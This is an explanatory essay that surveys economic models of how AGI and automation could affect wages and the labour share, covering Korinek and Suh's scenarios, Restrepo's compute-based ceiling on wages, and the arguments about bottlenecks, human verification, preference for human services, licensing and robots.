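If human work has no upper limit of complexity, automation may never reach every task. For that case, Korinek and Suh assume that machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks each year, so the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. The percentage is low if there is a thick tail of very complex tasks. As machines make everything else plentiful, output depends more and more on the few tasks that still need people, and firms bid up the pay for doing them.

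With the model's parameters, capital can grow by up to 18 per cent a year in the long run. As long as machines take over less than 9 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, wages grow at twice the rate of automation, so a rate of 1 per cent gives wage growth of 2 per cent. Above 9 per cent, investment starts to fall behind, and faster automation slows wage growth. At 15 per cent, wages grow by 6 per cent a year. Above 18 per cent, the tasks left to people shrink faster than capital can grow. Wages then drop to what a machine earns and stay there, even though some tasks always remain that only people can do.

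The outcome differs if human tasks have a maximum complexity, which Korinek and Suh think plausible because the brain's computing capacity is finite. Automation then reaches the last task on a definite date. From then on, an extra worker adds exactly as much to output as an extra machine, and no amount of saving can raise the wage above a machine's earnings. With enough capital, wages could be higher than ever just before that date. If capital is scarcer, wages fall earlier, as soon as there are too few machines per worker for the number of tasks machines can do.

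### The simulated scenarios

Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios. At the start of each, machines can do 61 per cent of tasks and workers receive 66 per cent of output.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of remaining tasks a year, without end | Rise roughly in line with output |
| AGI in 20 years | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
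| AGI in 5 years | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks within a few years, the rest slowly | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Output grows by about 2 per cent a year in the business-as-usual scenario, and by 18 per cent a year in the two AGI scenarios once wages have collapsed. By then the wage equals the return on a machine and, with these parameters, is nearly two-thirds below its starting level. In the last scenario the collapse is temporary, because some tasks still require people and investment eventually catches up with automation.

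Korinek and Suh took the dates from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, rather than from their model. He estimated in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. The growth rate of 18 per cent also rests largely on an assumption, that a machine able to do every task produces half its own cost in output each year. If it produced only a fifth, growth would be 3 per cent. The order of events, with wages rising before they collapse, depends much less on such assumptions.

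In *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, Korinek (2023) gave each of the first three scenarios a probability of more than 10 per cent. He also warned that regulation, slow-moving organisations and chip shortages could delay AGI's spread through the economy. Korinek and Suh examine chip shortages in a version of the model in which compute cannot do the work of other machines. When AI suddenly becomes able to do many new tasks, people keep doing them at first because there is too little compute to replace the workers. This delays the fall in wages but does not prevent it, because wages fall as firms add compute. They start to rise again once no people are left in those tasks.

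Other extensions change the results more. If a tenth of output depends on something that nobody can make more of, such as land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour loses its scarcity value after 25. The limited resource holds back investment, so automation always outpaces the accumulation of capital eventually. If machines also automate research, technology can improve so fast that wages rise again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh did not combine the two extensions in one model, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger. If workers differ in skill, a shrinking minority could earn more and more while everybody else's pay falls to what a machine earns.

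They also asked what a government could do if it cared only about wages. In the 20-year scenario, it would leave automation unrestricted until about year 14 and then slow it down. Wages would keep growing exponentially. The country would give up little output at first, but eventually almost all the output it could have had.

### When a falling labour share goes with rising wages

The labour share falls in nearly all of these scenarios. Wages can still rise, as in the earlier toy economy with nine machines, because the wage is the labour share multiplied by output per hour. If automation cuts the share from 60 to 57 per cent but raises output per hour by 10 per cent, the wage rises by 4.5 per cent.

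In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that, in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per hour of labour. If the actual share is above that wage-maximising share, automation that lowers it will raise wages, and if it is below, further automation will reduce them. In the ten-task economy, for example, the wage is highest when machines do three of the tasks if there are 100 machines, and four if there are 200.

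Autor and Kausik then estimated how the labour share affects wages in twelve rich countries, using data for the United States from 1954 to 2019 and for Japan, Britain and nine EU countries from 1995. They concluded that wages in all twelve would be higher if the labour share were lower. In the United States, a 1 per cent fall in the share, for example from 60 to 59.4 per cent of output, would raise the average wage by 2.4 per cent. By their estimate, the falling labour share accounts for 15.7 per cent of the growth in US wages since 1954. In the other countries the share rose slightly, which reduced wage growth by about 6 per cent.

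These numbers have a serious weakness, which is that they depend on the unit in which one measures capital. In the simplest version of Autor and Kausik's formula, with an elasticity of 1, the percentage rise in the wage for each 1 per cent fall in the labour share is

labour share × ln(capital per hour) − 1

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a labour share of 0.6 and $250 of capital per hour worked, the result is 2.3, close to their US estimate. If one counts the same capital in thousands of dollars, the figure for capital per hour is 0.25 and the result is −1.8, so automation now appears to cut wages. The economy is the same in both cases. The formula treats one unit of capital as equivalent to one hour of work, and there is no good reason why that unit should be a dollar. The theorem shows that a falling labour share can raise wages, but the estimates don't establish that it would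 do so today.

Autor and Kausik also assume that firms compete. They expect wages to fall too if the labour share falls because firms have gained market power. Even if the average wage rises, wages can fall in some sectors, and inequality can grow because few people own much capital.

Autor and Kausik's result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's. In both models, wages rise and then fall as automation proceeds with a given amount of capital, and more capital allows more automation before wages fall. The models differ on whether production always requires some human labour. Autor and Kausik's theorem assumes that the best labour share lies between zero and one, and their estimates use a production function with an elasticity below 1, in which output is zero without workers. More capital can then always make labour more valuable. Korinek and Suh allow the set of tasks that only people can do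 to become empty, after which more capital no longer raises wages. Data from 1954 to 2019 cannot show which assumption is right for AGI, because in all those years there was work that no machine could do.

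## An economy in which machines can do every job

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo works out what would happen to output and wages in the long run if a finite amount of compute could replace a person in any kind of work. This includes physical work, because computers can control machinery, and Restrepo counts the machinery's energy as part of compute. It also includes work that seems to need a human touch, such as therapy. A computer may be worse company than a good therapist, but he argues that enough compute could make up for this, since the system could have the skills of the world's best therapists, know the patient perfectly and never get tired.

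Restrepo also assumes that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit. Between 1980 and 2007, the capacity of the world's computers grew a thousandfold, from 10^15 operations per second (a one followed by 15 zeros) to 10^18. He estimates that it is now about 10^21.

### Why machines end up doing the essential work

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only if the amount of that work, or the value of an extra hour of it, does too. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. He calls other work supplementary, because output can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its value levels off. He suggests that crafts, hospitality, customer support and academic economics may be supplementary.

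Suppose that only people maintain the power grid. As compute grows, the economy produces more of everything else, but the number of grid engineers stays the same, so each hour of their work becomes more valuable. Suppose also that a computer system needs 1,000 units of compute to do an hour of this work, and that a unit of compute earns $3 elsewhere. Once the hour is worth more than $3,000, firms can make money by automating it. Its value must eventually pass $3,000, because it would rise without limit if only people did the work. By contrast, the value of an hour of pottery may level off at $40. If it takes $100 of compute to replace the potter for that hour, potters keep their work.

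Machines therefore end up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, while people either work alongside them or do supplementary work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, presents this as a prediction that most human work will survive. Restrepo raises it only as a possibility, and says nobody can yet tell which work is bottleneck and which is supplementary.

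At this stage, an extra grid engineer does an hour of work that would have taken 1,000 units of compute. The firm can use those units for something else, so hiring the engineer raises output by as much as adding 1,000 units of compute would. If all work is bottleneck work, then

output = *v* × (compute + the compute it would take to replace all workers)

where *v* is the output that one more unit of compute produces. People still add to output, but production no longer depends on them, as it does in the Cobb–Douglas function, where labour and capital multiply each other. Restrepo proves that AGI and growing compute turn multiplication into addition whatever production function the economy starts with, as long as doubling all inputs doubles output. Supplementary work that people keep adds a separate term, which matters less and less as compute grows.

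In a competitive market, workers earn what they add to output. The engineer therefore earns 1,000 × *v* an hour, the value of the compute saved. Potters earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise firms would replace them. These wages stay above zero because compute is scarce, and a firm that uses it to replace a worker can't use it to produce something else. But wages stop growing while output keeps rising with compute, so labour's share of income tends towards zero.

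### Halving the workforce in an automated economy

When half the workforce disappeared from a conventional economy, output fell by 36 per cent at once and by 50 per cent after capital had adjusted. If compute does nine times as much work as all people together, people do one unit of work in every ten. Losing half the people then leaves 9.5 units, so output falls by 5 per cent.

| Work done by compute | Labour share | Fall in output if half the workers disappear |
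|---|---|---|
| As much as all people | 50% | 25% |
| 9 times as much | 10% | 5% |
| 99 times as much | 1% | 0.5% |

In the conventional economy, the remaining workers' wages rose by 27 per cent until capital adjusted. In the automated economy, wages do not change, because an employer facing higher pay demands can rent compute instead. The labour shortage that Ruggles expects in the 2030s would then not raise young people's pay. If the whole population halved, output per person would almost double, but all the gain would go to the owners of compute.

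How close the world is to this economy depends on how much computation a human brain performs. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second. Lichtenberg mistakenly gives 10^18 as the figure for all human brains combined. On the estimates Restrepo cites, all the world's computers, at 10^21 operations per second, match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. To do nine times the work of 8.2 billion people, computing capacity would have to grow at least 700,000-fold. The research group Epoch AI found that the capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). At that rate, the required growth would take 11 to 15 years, if the trend could continue for that long.

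*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, could run on the chips that manufacturers can build from 2025 to 2027. Agents using the most capable models could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers, but the estimate counts hours whether or not an agent can do the job, so it does not mean that agents will soon do several times as much work as those people.

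### What sets the ceiling on wages

In Restrepo's model, a worker's hourly wage can't exceed the cost of the compute needed to replace an hour of their work. The H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second. If replacing a person takes as many operations as a brain performs, it would require 10 to 1,000 of these chips. In mid-October 2026 an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, the wage ceiling would be between $27 and $2,740 an hour. Many people in rich countries earn more than the lower figure, but hardly anybody earns more than the upper one.

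Today's software suggests that the true requirement may be much lower for some work. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports Nvidia's figure that one GB300 chip can run 57.5 agents at once. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that the B300, a chip of the same generation, rented for about $10.85 an hour in late November. An agent therefore costs roughly 19 cents an hour. If it can do a task as well and as quickly as a person, nobody can earn much more than that from the task. The agent's cost does not limit pay for work that AI cannot yet do.

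The compute requirement is also falling fast. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, based on tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. If the same were true of whole jobs, a ceiling of $2,740 would drop to about $16 within two years. In Restrepo's model, the compute requirement eventually stops falling, though nobody knows where, and wages settle at a level that depends on that stopping point.

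The price of compute depends on what other users will pay for it. If drug companies bid the rent of an H100 up to twice its current level, the lower ceiling would rise from $27 to $55 an hour. A bookkeeper earning $40 an hour would then be cheaper than the machine, even though the machine would be no worse at bookkeeping than before.

Rents for old chips normally fall, but by June 2026 one-year contracts for H100s and similar older chips had risen from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour, and cloud companies had sold out of chips to rent on demand, according to 中财网's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026). Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. A lasting surplus of chips would lower the ceiling on wages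 even if AI stopped improving.

### Doubts about the model

In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute could replace athletes, for instance, because spectators care about human struggle and achievement. They add that this hardly matters for growth, because output can grow without limit as long as machines can do enough of the other tasks. Restrepo could therefore use a weaker definition of AGI and keep most of his results.

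They have more serious doubts about his assumption that doubling compute and labour always doubles output. Scarce materials such as rare earths could hold back growth even if machines did all the work. As people get richer, they also spend more of their income on healthcare, education and entertainment, and they may want some goods only because others cannot have them. Supplementary work could therefore become a bottleneck as an economy grows richer.

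Restrepo assumes that compute will keep growing, but someone has to pay for that growth. Thompson and colleagues point out that the performance of ordinary processors improved by 52 per cent a year from 1994 to 2003 but by only 4 per cent a year from 2015 to 2018. AI chips have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. If neither chips nor algorithms improved any more, ten times as much compute would cost about ten times as much, and compute might never become cheap enough to replace many workers.

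Compute has kept growing since they wrote. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But much of this growth comes from higher spending. According to Epoch AI, investment in AI computing infrastructure has doubled to 1.4 per cent of US GDP. Six more doublings would take it to about 90 per cent, so rising spending cannot drive growth for very long.

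Better algorithms could keep AI improving. Thompson and colleagues themselves report that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in the compute used to train language models, compared with 45-fold from more efficient hardware. They also cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already do, which found that people would remain cheaper for many of them for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The price of AI performance has recently fallen much faster than that, although running the AI is only part of the cost of automating a job.

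If compute grows slowly, the transition may matter more than the end state. Restrepo finds that when compute is the limit, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. When knowing how to automate is the limit, firms automate each task as soon as they learn how, and wages jump up or down. Workers whose skills are still scarce may earn very high pay, which drops at once when machines can do the last of their tasks. Lichtenberg compares these workers to American construction workers, who earn about 32 per cent more on data centre projects than elsewhere. Thompson and colleagues expect limited compute to hold back the automation of some tasks and missing know-how to hold back others.

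### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists often reply to fears about jobs with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo developed to explain trade between countries. It holds that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that a machine and a person can each write contracts or cook meals:

| | Contracts per hour | Meals cooked per hour | Contracts given up per meal |
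|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The machine is better at both jobs, but the person gives up fewer contracts for each meal and so has a comparative advantage in cooking. Suppose that machines rent for $20 an hour and are plentiful enough to do both jobs, so their rental cost determines the price of each. A contract then costs 20 cents and cooking a meal costs $1. The person can earn 20 cents an hour by writing contracts or $2 by cooking. An hour of cooking pays for ten contracts, which would take the person ten hours to write.

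Machines also do some of the cooking. As Restrepo notes, Ricardo's principle does not require both sides to specialise. When one side is much larger, it produces both goods and sets their prices.

If ingredients are free, machines cannot make the cook worse off. An hour's pay still buys two meals, as many as the cook could make alone, and contracts have become much cheaper. Restrepo uses similar reasoning to prove that average wages would be higher after AGI than before it. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce as they used to. A competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so moving a small group of workers into such a zone cannot raise total output. The group must therefore add at least as much to output outside the zone as it would inside, and its pay equals what it adds outside.

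This proof depends on compute and human skill being the only scarce inputs. But the cook also needs ingredients, and growing them takes land. Suppose a meal costs $5, of which $4 is for ingredients and $1 is for cooking. Eight hours' pay, $16, buys three meals. If owners of data centres and solar farms bid up the price of land until the ingredients cost $19, a meal costs $20 and a day's pay doesn't buy one. The cook still has a comparative advantage in cooking, and still earns ten times as much from it as from writing contracts. A zone without AGI would not help, because people there would have to pay the same price for land.

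Restrepo acknowledges this problem but replies that AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and income from land would still rise combined. That combined rise helps a cook only if the cook owns land rather than renting it.

Thompson and colleagues object that Restrepo compares wages after AGI with those in an economy that has no compute at all, whereas today's workers already benefit from partial automation. Average wages after AGI could be higher than in that economy and still be lower than they are now. Thompson and colleagues also question whether workers would still earn what they add to output if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

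### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that scarce resources could push wages below what a person needs to stay alive. AGI that can replace people adds to the supply of labour, and because of diminishing returns, each extra worker adds less to output if the number of factories, roads and railways stays the same. The world's computing capacity doubles every few years, but doubling the American railway network would be an enormous task.

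But he argues that AGI could also build infrastructure and speed up research, which would raise wages. He expects this effect to last for many years but not for ever. If productivity grew by 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Progress must eventually slow, and then more AGI means less land and energy for each worker, human or artificial.

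Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth kept most people near subsistence in a similar way. Wages could not stay below that level, because people starved and the resulting shortage of workers pushed wages back up. Barnett argues that AGI would remove this floor. Its owners would keep adding machines as long as each one earned enough to cover its upkeep, which may cost less than feeding a person. According to Nvidia figures reported by Wccftech, an AI agent needs about 16 watts, while a human body runs on roughly 100. The comparison matters only for work that such an agent can do.

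Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He does not calculate these odds from a model. The odds are only for wages. He is broadly optimistic about living standards because people could live on investments, welfare and charity. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil make the same case in *Life after work* (2025), published by Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible.

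### The comparison with horses

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in the early 1980s. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s but only about 3 million by 1960. Horses could pull a plough as well in 1960 as in 1910, and they must have had a comparative advantage in something. But their work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them, and farmers could use the land that grew their oats for other crops. In *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek argues that no economic law requires technology to create jobs for people, and that it did so in the past because human labour was the bottleneck.

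The comparison with horses shows that a worker's pay can fall below the cost of keeping that worker alive, but it is a poor guide to what would happen to people. Horses owned nothing, so they could not have set up a zone without tractors, and their owners decided how many to feed and breed. People own land and capital, and they can vote for governments that tax the owners of machines. Some people would also keep their jobs because customers prefer a person or the law requires one.

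### When full automation raises wages

The economist Philip Trammell argues that full automation could move wages in either direction, because it would raise output but lower labour's share of it. Assuming that capital becomes plentiful, Trammell separates the question of whether machines are perfect or only close substitutes for people from the question of how output changes if both labour and capital double.

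| If labour and capital double, output | Close substitutes | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| less than doubles | Wages could rise or fall | Wages fall |
| doubles | Wages rise | Wages could rise or fall |
| more than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

Output may fall short of doubling if land is scarce, or more than double if a larger economy allows more specialisation. In one case from the middle row, which uses one of Trammell's formulas for close substitutes, machines can produce everything without people. Yet if capital rises from 1 to 100, the wage rises from 2 to 11, while the labour share falls from 50 to 9 per cent.

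If robots are perfect substitutes for human workers, as Restrepo also assumes, adding robots is like adding people. Wages stay the same when the population and its equipment grow in proportion. The effect of robots on wages then depends on how much capital it takes to build one. Wages rise if robots are expensive, because more of the extra output goes into equipment that makes people productive, and fall if robots are cheap.

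Trammell rejects Korinek and Suh's calculation that wages would settle at a low level after full automation. The result depends on which parameter they held fixed as machines became perfect substitutes for workers, and Trammell reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for that choice.

Barnett's long-run prediction belongs in the top right corner of the table. He replied to Trammell that they had identified almost the same conditions, which he finds plausible. Trammell considers the effect of scarce resources weak for now, because only a small share of output pays for them. In Barnett's formula, if that share is 5 per cent, wages fall by 29 per cent when labour and capital both grow a thousandfold. A 41 per cent rise in total factor productivity would offset this. Without technical progress, labour and capital would both have to grow by a factor of 10^20 for wages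 to fall by 90 per cent.

But Barnett's formula holds land's share of output constant. If machines cannot easily do without land or energy, the owners of these resources will receive a growing share of output as everything else becomes plentiful, and wages will fall sooner. Trammell limits his judgement to economies not too far from today's, so the two do not contradict each other. The evidence on resource shares makes a wage collapse within 20 years look less likely, unless a shortage of other capital causes it.

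Trammell describes how such a shortage could arise even if land is plentiful. In his model, people need tools to work, while other machines can produce goods on their own. If the machines that work alone become more productive, investors will move capital from tools to those machines. In a simple version of the model, where tools and labour each receive half of the output they produce together, the wage halves each time the productivity of these machines doubles. Restrepo's zone without AGI would not protect workers from this either, because they would have to compete for tools as well as land. Wages can still rise if the technology that people use also improves, even if it improves slightly more slowly than the machines that work alone.

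## Why some work might stay with people

Restrepo's results hold only if machines can do every kind of work at a finite cost and buyers do not mind whether a person did it. There are several reasons to doubt one premise or the other. Some would only delay full automation, while others could keep some work with people for as long as they have money to spend.

### Baumol's cost disease and weak links

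In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained why live music keeps getting more expensive, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. A Beethoven string quartet still takes four players as long to perform as it did in his day. Factory workers now produce many times more per hour, and their wages have risen with their output. Musicians' pay had to rise too, or few people would have become musicians. If factory productivity and all wages double, a concert costs twice as much relative to manufactured goods.

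Automation tends to move spending and jobs towards work that machines cannot speed up. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas notes that about 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 per cent do today. Farms produce more than ever, but people spend a smaller share of their income on food, and workers moved to factories and later to services.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) build a growth forecast on a similar idea. Every task in their model is essential, so the scarcest tasks, the weak links, limit total output. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3.

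Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks, with one worker on each, and machines then become able to do nine of them in unlimited amounts for nothing. Output does not become infinite. Jones and Tonetti's formula for the gain is

output after ÷ output before = (1 ÷ *r*)^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where *r* is the share of costs that went to the tasks people still do, here a tenth, and σ is the elasticity. With σ at 0.3, output rises to 2.7 times its old level. This assumes that the nine displaced workers stay idle. If they all learn the tenth task, ten times as much of it gets done.

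| Elasticity between tasks | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they all move to the last task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 times | 13 times |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |

At an elasticity of 0.3, anyone who does the last task earns 27 times as much as before, whether one person does it or ten. Everything else is free, so all income goes to the people doing that task, even though it limits total output.

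Spending on computers is one piece of evidence for a low elasticity. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out in an interview with Imas and Trammell that rising rents for AI chips may be a sign that this is changing.

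Jones and Tonetti project that if machines keep improving at their historical pace, growth will reach only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040. It then explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and therefore predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040.

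The historical pace is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated and when. On those estimates, machines in American business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half the estimated rate, that minimum drops to 0.1 percentage points.

Bottlenecks alone are a reason to expect delays in replacing human labour. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. But being a weak link doesn't prevent a task from being automated. If pay for a task rises 27-fold, as in Restrepo's example of the grid engineer, firms have a strong reason to automate it.

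The remaining tasks could in principle employ everybody, if people can learn them, but displaced workers often end up worse off. Imas told Patel that American telephone operators replaced by machines between 1920 and 1940 found other work, but at lower pay.

### Checking what machines produce

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that checking AI's work will be the lasting bottleneck. More compute and data make it cheaper for AI to do a task, but the cost of verifying the result depends on an expert's wage and experience, and on how long a mistake takes to show. A programmer may learn of an error within milliseconds, while an investor in a new company may wait years.

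Suppose an AI system drafts a contract for 50 cents and a lawyer charges $300 to check it. Better chips can reduce the cost of drafting but not the lawyer's fee. Catalini and colleagues call a task safe to automate only if the machine costs less than a person and the check costs less than the user is willing to pay for it. They expect a growing number of tasks to meet the first condition but not the second.

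Their model makes checking permanently valuable by assumption. It combines machine work with human steering and checking in a Cobb–Douglas function, so the people who steer and check keep the same share of income however many machines there are.

Catalini and colleagues themselves describe how the need for human checkers could fade. When experts correct an AI system, their corrections become training data for a system that makes fewer mistakes. Firms that automate junior jobs also stop training the next generation of experts, which makes human checking scarcer and more expensive.

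AI can check AI's work, but Catalini and colleagues warn that a checker with the same blind spots as the system it checks will miss the same errors. Two checkers that each miss one error in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their mistakes are unrelated, but still one in ten if they make the same mistakes. In a commentary on the paper, Buteau notes that its argument weakens if automated checkers turn out to fail independently, or if the cost of checking falls as fast as the cost of the work. In mathematics, a program can already check a formal proof line by line. The need for human checking therefore looks temporary where a clear test exists, and longer-lasting where results take years to appear.

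Checking AI's work is unlikely to employ many people at today's levels of output. If checking takes a twentieth of the time that doing the work used to take, output would have to grow 20-fold to keep the same number of people busy. Firms also pay for checks only if they bear the cost of mistakes. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to hire experts in fields such as healthcare, finance and defence, and to skip checks where the law is weak or the harm is spread across many people.

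Somebody must also compensate the customer when a machine makes a mistake, but that takes money more than labour. An insurer could do it with a lot of capital and a small staff, and much of the income would go to the insurer's owners.

### Work that customers want a person to do

A preference for people could permanently limit automation, because no advance in technology can make a robot into a human being. Chess programs have been stronger than the world champion for decades, yet people still pay to watch grandmasters. Many worshippers would presumably reject a robot priest, however good its sermons were.

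Imas thinks such demand reaches far beyond performers. He predicts the growth of a "relational sector", in which the human is part of what the customer buys. He includes education, care, hospitality and therapy, which employ nearly 50 million people in the United States, about three in ten workers. He also cites Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake and is hiring more baristas per shop.

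Three in ten is more an upper limit than an estimate, because much of the work in those jobs has no human element that customers value. Imas told Patel that doctors, for example, also fill in insurance forms and call drug companies. Patients may pay for a person to deliver a diagnosis and offer support, but not to do the paperwork. Imas said economists have no data on how much people would pay to keep a human in each kind of job.

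Surveys suggest a strong preference for human work, but what people say can differ from what they do. In a YouGov survey for the insurer Zurich, reported by Customer Experience Dive, consumers said they would pay more for human service. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people a short story and told some that a person had written it and others that AI had. Readers rated the story lower if they thought it was by AI, but they were willing to pay just as much to finish it. This was true even of the 36 per cent who said they valued human writing more.

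Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, ran a larger test with real money. They had 476 people, 180 of whom worked in creative industries, design computer games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent. An AI system also designed games with no human help. In the first study, buyers were willing to pay an average of 47 cents for a game designed by AI and 37 cents for one designed by a person. Across the whole experiment, AI's advantage was 6.8 cents when buyers did not know who designed a game and 6.0 cents when they did, and the difference between those two figures is well within chance. The experiment also counts against the idea that people will keep the job of deciding what to make, since the AI system did better on ideas and not just on coding.

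Imas's own research points the other way. In an experiment with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. A human-made print gained 44 per cent in value if it was the only copy, while an AI-made print gained 21 per cent. Buyers seem to pay extra for a human maker when the object is rare, but this premium may not apply to mass-market games and stories.

None of these experiments tested care work, in which the customer meets the worker. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people said how much they would pay each month for AI help with various parts of life. The median was $8.99 for support at work and $2 for mental health and emotional support. This fits a preference for human carers, but it could also mean that few respondents wanted such help from anyone. In *AI as Doctors*, Chan and Cutler (2026) designed a study of what people would pay for a doctor or an AI system, but it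 also relies on hypothetical choices.

Trammell raises a different objection in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Using a human service takes time, and that time becomes more valuable as the alternatives improve. Some people already prefer a driverless Waymo taxi to an Uber with a driver. A rich person who enjoys the Waymo more would not take the Uber even if it were free. Similarly, even people who still liked human actors could give up theatre if machine-made entertainment became good enough.

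### Law and licensing

Governments can reserve work for people even when machines could do it. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional. About a fifth of American workers, including doctors, lawyers, electricians and hairdressers, hold an occupational licence. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas lists physical presence, trust between people and rules that require human judgement among the reasons to expect a gradual transition.

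Licensing laws protect less work than you would expect from the number of licence holders. If the law requires a doctor's signature on every prescription, and AI prepares the prescriptions, one doctor may be able to sign as many in a day as 50 doctors used to write. The rule then protects the income of the doctor who signs, but not the other 49 jobs. To protect employment, a law would have to specify how much of the work a person must do.

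Such laws can last as long as voters want them, but they become more expensive as machines improve, and patients and clients can see the extra expense. Few people will campaign to change the law if a human lawyer costs twice as much as an AI system, but more will if the lawyer costs a thousand times as much. Some customers can also buy services from abroad, which is easy for tax advice but impossible for haircuts. The cost to a whole economy could be enormous, as it was in Korinek and Suh's model when the government slowed automation to support wages.

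### Physical work

Jones and Tonetti assume that half of all pay goes to cognitive work, which they define as anything a remote worker with a computer could do. The other half, about a third of GDP, goes to work that has to be done in person. If AI did all the cognitive work at no cost and nobody changed jobs, output in their model would rise by only 18 per cent.

Robots have lagged behind software partly because what is easy for people is often hard for machines, and the reverse, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. People evolved over millions of years to walk, see and handle objects, but not to play chess or do algebra. Jones and Tonetti expect that for at least several decades people will keep some work, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

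Most robots in use do one job. A driverless taxi can replace a driver but cannot carry the passenger's suitcase upstairs. General-purpose robots are at a much earlier stage. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household robot, with deliveries planned for 2026. It offered to have a human operator remotely guide the robot through chores it had not learned.

A $20,000 robot that worked 40 hours a week for three years would cost little more than $3 an hour, before repairs and electricity. The economist Marinescu complains that robots remain expensive, but that may soon be less true of the machine itself than of the work needed to make it competent and reliable. If a robot needs a remote operator for half of its tasks, somebody still has a job doing those tasks, possibly in a country with lower wages.

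Physical work covers more jobs than any other item on this list, but it is also the clearest example of work that people would keep only for a time. A human body of about 70 kilograms can do all of it, and no known law of physics prevents engineers from building a machine that can do the same. Even after they built the first good robot, manufacturing hundreds of millions of them would take years. Dementia care and kindergartens could keep their human staff for longer, because families may want a person there.

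### How much income protected work would earn

If machines end up doing everything except a few jobs that customers or the law reserve for people, labour's share of income could be close to 100 per cent or close to zero, depending on the economic model.

Trammell's Forethought essay has an example in which people enjoy machine-made goods and human services:

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*))

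Here *K* is the amount of machine-made goods per person, *L* is the amount of human services per person, and e is about 2.718. The goods can provide at most 10 units of satisfaction and the services at most 1, so people care far more about the goods and could live well without the services. Suppose *L* stays at 1, because the number of people does not grow, while machines produce more and more. Each one's price depends on how much satisfaction one more unit of it provides.

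| Machine-made goods per person | Labour share if they are more of the same | Labour share if each unit is a new kind of good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 5 | 52% | 2% |
| 10 | 99% | 1% |

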